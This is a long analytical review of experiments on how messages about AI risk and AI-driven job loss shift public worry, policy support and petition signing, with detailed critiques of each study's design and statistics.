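A reader who hears that efforts to make AI safe are going well has less reason to support a pause in AI development. In the experiment, support for a pause was lower among people who felt more hopeful and higher among those who felt more afraid. A campaign for a pause might therefore do best by appealing to fear, while a campaign for a regulator might do better if it also explains how the regulator would work.

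This explanation is less certain than the effects of the articles, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings. Someone who already feared AI would probably report more fear after reading and also want more regulation, even if the article had changed nothing.

The hope article's lead on regulation may also be due to chance. With 300 people per group, a comparison between two articles can reliably detect differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, and two articles on the same subject could easily differ by less. Roniger wrote all three articles, one for each appeal, and acknowledges that they differ in more than emotion. Roniger also says the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Repeating the study with several articles for each appeal would show whether hope helps or whether this hopeful article was just a good one.

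### What self-reported change measures

Roniger asked people what they thought and compared the groups. In a pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson asked people whether reading had changed their minds. 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

Self-reports like these probably exaggerate the change. To answer accurately, people have to compare how worried they are now with how worried they were a few minutes earlier. Many will instead report only how worried they feel now. A person who has feared AI for years may choose "much more concerned" because it is the most worried answer on offer. Others may guess that the researcher hopes the alarming text worked, and answer accordingly.

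The answer options also favoured an increase. Participants could say they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned, so they had three ways to report a rise and only one to report a fall. About a third of those who reported a rise chose "slightly".

Of the 100 participants, 20 were Wilson's friends and family, who had already heard a lot about AI risk from him. But they don't explain much of the result, because even if all 20 said they were more concerned, 59 of the 80 strangers (74%) did too.

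Wilson's comparison between texts is more informative than the 79%, because he randomly assigned each person to one of four. If people exaggerate equally whichever text they read, the exaggeration cancels out. The scores below run from −1 for a fall to 3 for the largest rise, with 25 people per text:

| Text | Average time in survey | Concern | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from experts | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
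| Why AI might pursue its goals too literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| An analogy about superintelligence | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The expert warnings produced the second-highest level of concern, although they took the least time to read. They included a letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders, Musk among them, and a survey of about 2,700 AI researchers. These experts are a broader group than the three executives in the July dial tests, and conservatives might trust them more, but Wilson did not report results by ideology.

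The story scored highest on both outcomes. It began with real misbehaviour by chatbots, then described increasingly serious hypothetical events, an order somewhat similar to the one Engagious recommends. Real examples alone can't explain the story's higher scores, because the text about goals included some of the same examples and scored lowest on concern.

None of the differences between texts was statistically significant. Wilson also reports Cohen's f, an effect size that in this analysis measures how much the texts differed from each other. It was 0.23 for concern and 0.18 for regulation. Wilson interprets it as the impact of the reading material, but it would be zero if all four texts had large, identical effects. With four groups of 25, equally persuasive texts would typically produce a value of about 0.18 by chance, which is roughly the figure for regulation.

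### What a self-selected audience does to the figures

In Kestin and Soares's Harvard survey, people gave an estimate both before and after the event, so they did not have to remember their earlier views. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the 89 people moved to a higher range and 7% to a lower one.

The Harvard figure of a third is far below Wilson's 79%, but the two are not directly comparable. The Harvard audience spent an hour on the subject, including about 35 minutes in which Kestin put counterarguments to Soares. The answer options were also broad, so a person who went from 42% to 58% stayed in the same range and counted as unchanged. Still, the Harvard figure is based on changes in people's answers, whereas Wilson's relies on people saying that they had changed.

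Before the event began, 93% of the audience agreed with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. The surveys were two years apart and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By comparison, 27% of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely. The audience's starting estimate of 50.5% is therefore almost no evidence of what the public thinks.

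Self-selection could make the change in estimates either too large or too small. Sympathetic people may accept the speaker's arguments more easily, but they may also have heard them before. The results varied a lot with how familiar people were with the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
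| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before, and that person moved up.)

A talk to newcomers might therefore shift opinion by more than 6 points. But these newcomers had chosen to attend, and others might walk out or argue back. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have felt they could not have known much before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

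Of the 129 people who answered before the event, 40 did not answer afterwards. If those 40 did not change their minds, the mean rise for all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. If some left because they disliked what they heard, the rise could be even smaller.

After the event, 96% of the 89 agreed with the CAIS statement. There was little room for agreement to rise further, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Calling something a global priority is different from supporting a particular law, and Kestin and Soares did not ask about any laws.

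Organisers of a future talk could create a control group by accepting more sign-ups than the room has seats, admitting people by lottery and surveying everyone before and after. The result would still apply only to people who had wanted to attend.

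## Telling or showing workers that AI could do their own job

Most of the messages so far used the same wording for every reader in a group. A bookkeeper can read that AI may replace workers in many occupations, agree, and still assume that the message is about other people. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) reports a German survey in which 66% of workers expected employees in general to need more training in future, but only 50% expected this for people in their own occupation.

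General information about automation may not change what people believe about their own jobs. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) cites an experiment by Ladreit in which people learned about the effects of automation on the whole economy. Participants changed their minds about the overall risk, but not about the risk to their own occupation, and their views on policy stayed the same.

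Researchers have tried making the risk personal, either by giving workers a figure for the risk to their own occupation or by showing them what AI can do. Both can change opinions about policy. But a personal message is often good news, which can make people less worried.

### A job-loss figure for each occupation

Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022, all of them working or looking for work. They first asked respondents how likely they were to lose a job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. About 18% of workers saw no risk, and 3% were certain it would happen.

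Half of the respondents formed the control group and saw no figure. The others saw an average risk for their occupation next to their own guess, in red if the figure was higher than the guess and green if it was lower.

The figure was the average answer that workers in each occupation had given to almost the same question in a 2020 survey, not a forecast. Golin and Rauh told half of the treated workers that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and the other half that it was the opinion of people "like you" in similar jobs. Economists at Oxford had analysed the 2020 survey, but Golin and Rauh admit that "experts" was a flattering word for the source. Some of the averages were probably based on very few people. At least one worker who had guessed 0% saw a figure of 100%, which is possible only if everyone from that occupation in the 2020 survey had been certain of losing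 their job.

The results show how workers react to a number, whether or not it is right. The experiment is still valid, because the figures only had to change what people believed.

About 55% of treated workers saw a figure above their own guess. The table compares the answers of these workers, and of those who saw a figure below their guess, with the control group's.

| Outcome | Figure up to 50 points above the guess | Figure 50 to 100 points above the guess | Figure below the guess |
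|---|---|---|---|
| Support for redistribution (taxes, unemployment benefits, basic income) | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.34 standard deviations | No systematic change |
| Stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union | +2.8 points | +9.3 points | No change |
| Stated likelihood of retraining or changing occupation | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Workers who saw a figure at least 50 points above their guess also wanted the average income tax rate to be 4 percentage points higher. Support for spending on adult training and income support for the poor rose by 0.29 standard deviations among these workers and fell by 0.25 among those whose figure was at least 50 points below their guess. This was the only area where good news had about as large an effect as bad news.

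The most striking result is a rise of 0.77 in the logarithm of the preferred monthly basic income. The bad news may have caused this by persuading a minority of workers to accept the idea of a basic income, without making everyone want a bigger one. Golin and Rauh added 1 to each amount before taking the logarithm, which keeps answers of zero in the data and gives a lot of weight to anyone who moves away from zero. A worker who goes from $0 to $1,000 a month adds ln(1,001) − ln(1) = 6.9. If one worker in nine did this and nobody else changed their answer, the average would rise by 0.77. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people wanted more than twice as much money, as a rise of that size in a logarithm normally would.

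Golin and Rauh looked at 20 outcomes, so a few of the smaller effects could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better for the effect of seeing a figure than for the difference between good and bad news. The researchers chose at random which workers saw a figure, but whether it was good or bad news depended on what the worker had guessed, and people who guess low may differ in other ways from people who guess high. The researchers adjusted for the guess, the occupation and many personal characteristics, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

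The source of the figure made little difference. The effect on views about redistribution seemed larger when the figure came from "people like you" (0.31 standard deviations per 100-point gap between the figure and the worker's guess) than when it came from experts (0.14), but chance could explain this.

### Two workers who see the same 40%

Imagine two workers in the same occupation who both learn that the risk of losing their job to AI is 40%. One had guessed 20% and the other 60%. People rarely accept a new figure completely, so each moves part of the way towards it:

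new belief = old guess + w × (figure shown − old guess)

Here w is the weight a person gives the figure, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (accepts it completely). Suppose w is 0.25 for both workers.

| | Worker who guessed 20% | Worker who guessed 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure shown | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| New belief | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Change | +5 points | −5 points | 0 |

Both workers learned something and changed their minds, but their average belief did not change. If worry rises and falls with belief, average worry will not change either, and a researcher who compared only the averages would report that the message had no effect.

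In the American experiment, the average difference between the figure workers saw and their own guess was only 2.4 points, though individual differences ranged from 98 points below the guess to 100 points above it. Golin and Rauh's estimates imply that comparing everyone who saw a figure with everyone who did not would show support for redistribution rising by about 0.06 standard deviations. That average conceals a rise of 0.34 among workers who got the worst news.

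Effects on policy support may not cancel out even when changes in belief do. Suppose bad news makes the first worker 2 points more likely to support a policy and good news leaves the second worker's view unchanged. The average effect is then 1 point. If half of respondents already support the policy, a study would need roughly 39,000 people in each arm to detect that effect reliably. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by asking respondents to guess the figure before showing it, then analyzing those who guessed too low separately from those who guessed too high.

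Asking workers for their own estimate first makes everyone, including the control group, think about losing their job. A worker who has just typed "60%" may already be more worried than one who has never considered the question, so being told the figure can then add less to their worry.

### Automatable tasks in Germany

Lergetporer and colleagues measured how far workers move their own estimates towards an expert figure. In May and June 2022 they asked 3,012 employed people in Germany what share of the core tasks in their occupation a machine could do. They then showed a randomly chosen group the share for their occupation according to the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute's figures were based on experts' judgments of which tasks in each occupation existing technology could fully automate.

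About 68% of workers underestimated the share, 21% overestimated it, and 11% came within 5 points. The largest errors were in the most exposed occupations, where the median guess was 30% and the median true figure was 75%. In less exposed occupations, the median guess was 20% and the true figure was 25%. Guesses were similar in the two groups, so workers in exposed jobs mostly did not know their jobs were exposed. They were also slightly less confident in their answers.

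As a manipulation check that didn't repeat the same question, the researchers then asked everyone about the tasks they personally did at work. On average, control-group workers estimated the automatable share of their own jobs at 25.3 points below the true figure for their occupation, and the information closed 7.0 points of this gap. This is a weight of a little over a quarter, so the 0.25 in the example above is fairly realistic. Workers may have had good reasons for not changing their estimates more, because the figure was for the whole occupation and they knew which of its tasks they did.

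| Outcome | At least half of tasks automatable | Less than half of tasks automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own tasks that the worker thinks is automatable | +12.9 points | −2.4 points |
| Concern about future work | +0.16 standard deviations | Small, not significant |
| Likelihood of further training within two years | +4.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Likelihood of retraining for a new occupation within two years | +5.2 points | +1.5 points |

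Across all workers, concern rose by about 0.10 standard deviations. People in exposed occupations became more worried that technology would replace many of their tasks and that their job would disappear within a few years. They were also willing to give up an extra 2.6 percentage points of their wages while training; the control group as a whole would give up 9.6%. The effects among workers in exposed occupations remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes, but the differences between exposed and less exposed workers did not. Those differences are therefore less certain than the effects in the table's middle column.

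This partial movement towards a figure may also explain something odd in the American results. After adjusting for occupation, earnings and other characteristics, workers who were certain of losing their job scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on support for redistribution than workers who saw no risk. Yet showing people a figure 100 points above their guess raised support by only 0.22. Suppose Americans also moved a quarter of the way. Then a gap of 100 points changed their belief by 25 points, and the effect of a full 100-point change in belief would be:

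0.22 / 0.25 = 0.88 standard deviations

This is almost exactly the difference between fearful and fearless workers. The close match is luck, because the margin of error on the 0.22 alone allows anything from about 0.05 to 1.7, and American workers may have moved more or less than German ones. But the calculation shows that, as with Menon and Zhang's dates, a message can have a small effect even if the belief it targets has a large effect.

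### Higher taxes in America, more training in Germany

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on what worried workers want. Americans who got bad news wanted more redistribution and were more inclined to join a union, but no more inclined to retrain. Germans in exposed occupations became more willing to train, but their views on policy did not change.

Part of this is due to the questions. Lergetporer and colleagues asked about training policies, such as making courses compulsory for people whose occupations are changing, which 62.5% of the control group favoured. They did not ask about taxes or a basic income, so their null result is not evidence about support for redistribution.

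The kind of news people received may explain some of the disagreement about retraining. Germans were further from the truth, so the information was usually bad news for them, while the American figures were good news for nearly half of those who saw them. But this can't explain all of it, because even Americans who received very bad news did not become more willing to retrain.

The kind of information probably matters. A secretary who learns that machines can do 75% of the tasks in the occupation can imagine getting better at the remaining 25%, or learning to run the machines. A worker who is told there is a 75% chance of losing the job within ten years doesn't learn which skills would help, and unemployment benefits look more useful. The German figure also described what technology could already do, and the German training questions covered the next two years, while the American questions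 covered the next ten. German law also lets the government pay up to the full cost of longer courses for workers affected by technological change, so training may have seemed more practical there.

The German results fit what campaigners heard in the focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where many people saw retraining as their own responsibility.

At the end of the survey, Lergetporer and colleagues offered everyone more information about training and how to pay for it. Only 38.6% looked at it, and workers who had seen the figure for their occupation were no more likely to look than the others. This is the closest that either experiment comes to observing action, and it suggests that the rise in stated willingness may not lead more workers to take a course. The treated workers also did not choose new occupations that were harder to automate, perhaps because they had seen a figure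 only for their current one.

Both surveys took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the German ratings were based on what machines could do in 2019. An office worker today would start from a different guess and presumably see a higher figure.

### Watching a language model do the work

A demonstration lets workers judge for themselves what AI can do, instead of trusting someone else's judgement expressed as a percentage. In an unpublished 2025 study called *What If You See It?*, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their occupation.

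According to a one-sentence summary in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution. The summary does not give the size or direction of the change, though support presumably rose.

If so, the videos worked differently from Golin and Rauh's figures, which raised support for redistribution. Perhaps people favor the policy that addresses what they have just been thinking about. Reading about losing a job may make workers think about money, and redistribution would compensate them after the loss. Watching an AI model do their job may instead make them think about the model, which a tax or a rule might stop from replacing them.

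An earlier experiment in Spain had similar results. Gallego and co-authors found in 2022 that information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. They used information rather than videos, so people can react this way without seeing a machine at work. But in Zhang's experiments, information about the risk to respondents' own jobs changed factual beliefs and not policy preferences.

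### Using ChatGPT to do the work

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) had people use AI themselves. The polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom for the study in July 2023. All of them already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them and only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week.

Participants did three short office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it. To make people try hard, they promised a bonus to the best 10% in each group.

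The researchers preregistered predictions that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about the technology, and that this fear would make them want more government help. The second prediction follows the usual explanation in political economy, that people want insurance against risks they face themselves.

The prediction about the government was roughly right, but the rest was wrong:

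| Outcome | People who used ChatGPT, compared with those who did not |
|---|---|
| Expect to lose their job to AI, software or a robot within five years | No significant change |
| Expect to lose their job to someone better with technology | No significant change |
| See AI as beneficial, to people like them or generally | 5 to 8 points more likely |
| Call AI a serious threat to humanity, or want government limits on some uses | 7 to 10 points less likely |
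| Think the government should provide training opportunities | Clear increase |
| Think the government should provide jobs, or support the unemployed | Small increases, borderline significant |
| Place themselves on the political left or right | Further left |

The study could have missed a modest increase in fear. If about 10% of the control group expect to lose their job, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 3.6 points. A rise from 10% to 13% would fall within that margin, even though it would mean 30% more people expecting to lose their job. But a large increase in fear seems unlikely, because attitudes to AI improved.

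People who used ChatGPT had just answered three questions about what the government should provide when they described their politics. The researchers suggest that some of those who said it should provide more then described themselves as further left to be consistent with those answers, which is more likely than that they became left-wing in half an hour.

### Support for policy without personal fear

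People who used ChatGPT wanted the government to do more, even though they felt no more threatened by AI. Haslberger and colleagues think using it made them worry about others. Someone who writes a better email in half the time may expect to benefit from AI, but may also realise that a colleague who can't use it will struggle. Political scientists call such concerns about society sociotropic, rather than self-interested.

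This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not preregister it, and their main questions did not ask how AI would affect other people's jobs. Training also had the largest effect of the three policies. Participants had just learned how useful it was to know how to use ChatGPT, so they may have thought that teaching this skill would work, without feeling any more concern for others. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking participants both how many people they expect to lose their jobs and how much training would help.

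Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, also argue that attitudes to AI regulation probably reflect both self-interest and concern for society. If they are right, measuring only people's fear for their own jobs will miss part of why messages about jobs change political views.

The British averages also hide some opposite movements, much like those of the two workers in the example. These are the shares who thought they would probably lose their job to someone with better technological skills:

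| Group | Did not use ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 7% |
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| People with a degree | 11% | 8% |
| People without a degree | 6% | 14% |

Using ChatGPT seems to have reassured women and worried people without degrees. People without degrees may have noticed how much the tool improved their writing and concluded that a colleague who used it well would be hard to compete with. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, because the researchers split the sample by gender, education, age and occupation, looked at many outcomes, and had at most a few hundred people from each group in each arm.

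Men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's fell by about the same amount. The overall effect was slightly positive only because the sample contained more men, who were more likely to have ChatGPT accounts in 2023. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been roughly zero. The increase in support for training also came entirely from men. A sample with a different mix of people could therefore produce a different overall result, even if individuals reacted just as they did here.

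### When a personal message reassures

These experiments show at least three ways in which a risk can become less frightening when it becomes personal, though people often assume the opposite.

A personal risk figure can be good news. A worker who feared a 60% risk and learns that it is 40% should relax a little, and nearly half of the Americans who saw a figure had guessed too high. A campaign that sent every worker a personal figure would therefore calm many who were already worried, and those are often the people it most needs. It could send figures only to workers in exposed occupations, but some of them will have guessed too high as well. Deliberately leaving out the good news would also mislead people.

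Workers may also see AI as a benefit to themselves. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Lall reports that highly exposed workers in Western Europe tend to expect AI to make them more productive and thereby improve their pay and job prospects. Workers in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution and of the left. An accountant who hears that AI can do half of an accountant's tasks might imagine losing the job or finishing work earlier, and the term "exposed to AI" covers both possibilities.

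It helps to ask workers about both the risks and the opportunities they expect from AI, because a single question about whether AI will affect their job can get the same "yes" from someone who expects a promotion and someone who expects to be laid off. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked people in Great Britain about the personal risks and opportunities they expected from AI at work, since each may affect political attitudes differently.

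Finally, people know a lot about their own jobs and may use that knowledge to dismiss a warning, while a vague warning about other people's work is harder to argue with. A nurse can't easily check a claim that AI will transform health care. But if the warning is about the nurse's own ward, the nurse immediately thinks of the patient who needs lifting and the relative who needs comforting. Such objections are sometimes sound and sometimes wishful thinking. None of the experiments directly tests whether people dismiss warnings this way, but it would help explain why German workers moved only a quarter of the way towards the figure for their occupation.

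A demonstration can produce any of these reactions, and which one it produces probably depends on the details. In the study by Anelli and co-authors, workers only watched videos of AI doing their main task. In the British experiment, people were in charge, and they used ChatGPT's help on generic tasks that could earn them a bonus. The videos may have made AI look like a replacement, while the British tasks may have made it look like a tool. This would explain why support for limiting AI fell in the British experiment and presumably rose in the other.

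But the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The British participants had all chosen to open a ChatGPT account, so they may have liked AI more than most people do. They also used the models of mid-2023, which needed much more supervision than current ones. To isolate the effect of being in charge, researchers could randomly assign workers in one occupation either to watch an AI model do a task or to use the same model to do that task themselves.

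Outside experiments, using AI does not seem to be linked to more or less fear. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, American workers who used generative AI at work saw, on average, about the same risk of losing their job to it as those who did not. This comparison can't show how using AI affects workers' fear, because users and non-users have different jobs. Opposite reactions among users could also cancel out in the average, for example if some feel confident in their skills and others are alarmed at what the tool can do.

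### Personalised risk studies in 2026

Two more recent projects give people information about their own jobs, but their public listings don't include results. One of them, *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, listed on a conference programme for 25 April 2026, uses a survey experiment to test how correcting people's beliefs about the automation risk to their jobs affects economic anxiety and support for public policies.

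The French study is larger, and its registration gives more detail. Aghion (2026), in *AI Survey France*, planned with four colleagues to survey about 5,000 people and show half of them an infographic about their occupation, using a classification with about 400 categories. The infographic scores the occupation from 0 to 100 on three things:

- automation, or how far AI can substitute for the worker;
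- augmentation, or how far AI can make the worker more productive;
- simplification, or how far AI can make the tasks easier.

It also gives examples of affected tasks and shows how exposed the occupation is compared with others. A language model produced the scores from descriptions of each occupation.

Separate scores for automation and augmentation describe what AI might do to a job better than a single risk figure, because they distinguish replacement from help. A worker whose occupation scores 30 for automation and 80 for augmentation could reasonably feel better after seeing both. One of the two main outcomes is whether people see AI as more of a threat or an opportunity for their own job. The researchers also planned to ask about redistribution, AI regulation, support for displaced workers, and intentions to train or look for another job.

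With 2,500 people in each group, the study can reliably detect a difference of about 4 percentage points on a yes/no question that splits people evenly. But the average effect could be close to zero if the infographic alarms workers in some occupations and reassures workers in others. The registration does not list a question asking workers how exposed they expect their job to be before they see the infographic. The researchers could still use the answers of control-group workers in similar occupations to estimate what treated workers would otherwise have believed, but this would be less precise than asking each worker beforehand.

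The infographic shows all three scores at once, so simply comparing the two groups cannot show which score changed people's minds. Comparing occupations might help, but jobs that score high on automation also differ from other jobs in pay, education and much else.

The registration is also less useful than usual because it came late. Fieldwork began on 2 April 2026 and was due to end on 30 April, but the researchers did not register the study until 27 April, when they could already have seen most of the answers. There is no sign that they changed their plans as a result, but registering before fieldwork began would have ruled that out.

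## Political speeches about AI and jobs across society

Politicians who talk about AI usually describe its effects on workers and the economy in general, not on the listener's own occupation. In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues tested three speeches of this kind on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A warning about job losses made people more likely to want policymakers to intervene, but no more willing to sign a petition than people who read nothing. When the researchers questioned some participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views.

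### Three speeches and a quiz

The researchers wrote the speeches and did not attribute them to any real politician or party. Each speech contains a forecast about AI and automation and promises of policies to match, and ends with the same line about an economy in which everyone can thrive.

| Speech | Forecast | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work | Promote AI and automation |
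| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with "tech tycoons" taking more of the gains | Protect workers |
| Balanced | Uncertain: either of these could happen | Do both |

A control group read no speech, so a comparison with it measures the combined effect of the forecast and the promise. Readers of the pessimistic speech may want intervention because they think jobs are at risk, or because a politician has just offered to intervene.

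After reading the speech, participants had to pick its two subjects from a list of five. The other three options were aid to Ukraine, interest rates and cancer medicines. Participants could reread the speech, but they could not continue until they got both subjects right. Few message experiments have such strong evidence that people took in the text.

The quiz also reinforced the message. Readers of the pessimistic speech had to tick "How AI and automation reduce employment opportunities" before they could continue, and then went straight to the questions about policy. Battiston and colleagues saw this reinforcement as an advantage, but the effects are probably larger than an ordinary speech would produce, since voters don't take a quiz after hearing one.

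The researchers registered the study as *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024) about three weeks before fieldwork began.

### More demand for intervention, but of no particular kind

The figures for the speeches are differences from the control group, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Control group | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks policymakers should intervene on AI and automation | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
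| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | – | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Gives pro-market reasons | – | +8.3 | +2.9 | No clear change |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

Opinion on intervention moved in the direction each speech argued for, and a rise of 6.7 points is large for three short paragraphs. The 12.1-point rise in mentions of job losses is harder to interpret. People were asked for two arguments just after reading about job losses and answering a quiz about them, so some may have repeated the speech without becoming more worried.

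The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the change was not statistically significant. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries. But the gap between Italy and Germany is about 8 points with a standard error of about 3, so the true effect may have been larger in Italy.

Respondents then chose as many policies as they favoured from a list of nine. The researchers combined some of the policies into groups. The figures below leave out 541 people who failed an attention check, and an asterisk marks changes significant at the 5% level.

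| Policy | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on firms that use robots | −1.6 | +0.5 | +2.4* |
| Breaking up or regulating technology companies | +2.4* | +4.8* | +2.5* |
| Redistribution (minimum wage, basic income, unemployment benefits, lower taxes on labour) | +2.7* | +2.9* | +2.7* |
| Education and training | +5.7* | +5.1* | +3.3* |
| Tax credits for innovation | +3.8* | +3.9* | +0.4 |

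Only support for the robot tax and the tax credits clearly varied with the content of the speeches. Support for redistribution rose by the same amount whether people had read that AI would create jobs or destroy them. If the experiment had included only the pessimistic speech and the control group, the researchers could easily have concluded that a warning about job losses makes people want redistribution.

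### From willingness to a signature

The survey then offered respondents three Change.org petitions, one matching each speech, and they could choose one or decline. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only 320 people did, which is about 3% of the sample and roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would.

Some of this gap comes from the survey's design. Partway through the survey, people said whether they would sign the petition, but the link to it appeared only on the last page, after several more screens of questions. They then had to leave the survey and sign on a public website. Battiston and colleagues wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company did not allow it.

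They also could not match signatures on Change.org to the speeches people had read. The experiment therefore estimates the speeches' effect on stated willingness to sign, but not on actual signing.

Even if the signatures had been matched, a comparison could have reliably detected only differences of about 1.2 percentage points or more, because 3% of people signed and each arm had about 3,000 people. A speech would have to increase signatures by around 40% to produce a difference that large.

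Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The *Analysis Plan for "Beliefs and Attitudes on Automation and AI"* had predicted that the pessimistic petition would come first. It had also predicted very low mobilisation overall. Very few people signed, but 45% of the control group said they would.

### Did two of the speeches put people off?

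Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces engagement, and that this helps explain why politicians have hesitated to campaign on it. Their evidence is that willingness to sign fell by about 3 points after the optimistic and balanced speeches, but the quiz may have caused some or all of that fall.

Only people who read a speech had to take the quiz, and many dropped out at that point. The four arms began at about the same size, but the speech arms ended up about 18% smaller than the control group. Careless respondents presumably dropped out more often than others, so more of them remained in the control group than in the speech arms.

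Careless respondents may also say yes to petitions more often. The question had four possible answers, one refusal and three petitions, so someone who clicks at random agrees to sign 75% of the time. Suppose that attentive people agree 42% of the time, and that half of the missing 18% would have clicked at random. The control group, which still contains them, would then show:

0.91 × 42% + 0.09 × 75% = 45%

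The arms with a speech would show 42%. That is a fall of 3 points, even if the speeches had no effect.

Two other results fit this explanation. When the researchers removed people who had made several mistakes in the quiz, the fall roughly doubled, to 6.4 points for the optimistic speech and 6.5 for the balanced one. They take this as a sign that the speeches affected attentive readers more. But the control group had not taken the quiz, so this step removed careless people only from the other groups. The fall was also concentrated among people without clear prior opinions about AI and jobs, a category that included anyone whose written answer made no sense.

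The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income and employment, which made their results slightly stronger. This adjustment can't correct for carelessness among people who are otherwise alike.

If people who rush through a list tick fewer boxes, careless answers could also help explain why every speech raised support for redistribution and training. But they are a poor explanation for the greater demand for intervention. Under the same assumptions, losing people who answer yes or no at random would raise that demand by only about 1.4 points, compared with the 6.7 observed.

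Comparing the speeches with each other mostly avoids this problem, because everyone who read a speech took a quiz. Readers of the pessimistic speech were about 4 points more willing to sign than readers of either of the others, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The pessimistic speech may therefore have raised willingness a little, and the quiz may have hidden the increase.

### Policy support as a measure of mobilisation

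Even so, the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention much more than willingness to sign. Although 71% favoured intervention, hardly anyone signed, so an organiser who looked only at policy support would have overestimated people's willingness to act.

People can say that policymakers should intervene without doing anything themselves. Those whose opinions change may also be the wrong people to mobilise. The pessimistic speech increased mentions of job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic, and the optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. Battiston and colleagues had thought the speeches might instead reinforce existing beliefs. Someone who has only recently come to believe that AI threatens jobs is probably less ready to act on it than someone who has worried for years.

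Public opinion about AI's economic effects has room to shift in either direction. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents saw AI as economically harmful in several ways, while 33.5% thought it would complement workers' skills and benefit firms and consumers.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides much more evidence on real signatures. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, so petition signing can respond strongly to a message. People could sign straight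 after the conversation, through a pop-up window in the survey.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. When the researchers told the chatbot to give facts, support for the petition rose by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 under other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount either way. In the second experiment, which compared eight approaches, the factual one was among the best at changing opinions but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points.

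Across 15 versions of the conversation, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, but with only 15 data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. The researchers also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. They describe this as the difference between persuasion and mobilisation.

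Their results fit the speech experiment well, although none of their petitions was about AI and jobs, and they paid people to talk to the chatbot for about seven minutes. A campaign that picks messages by their effect on policy support will tend to pick those that win over doubters, and may overlook those that get supporters to sign petitions.

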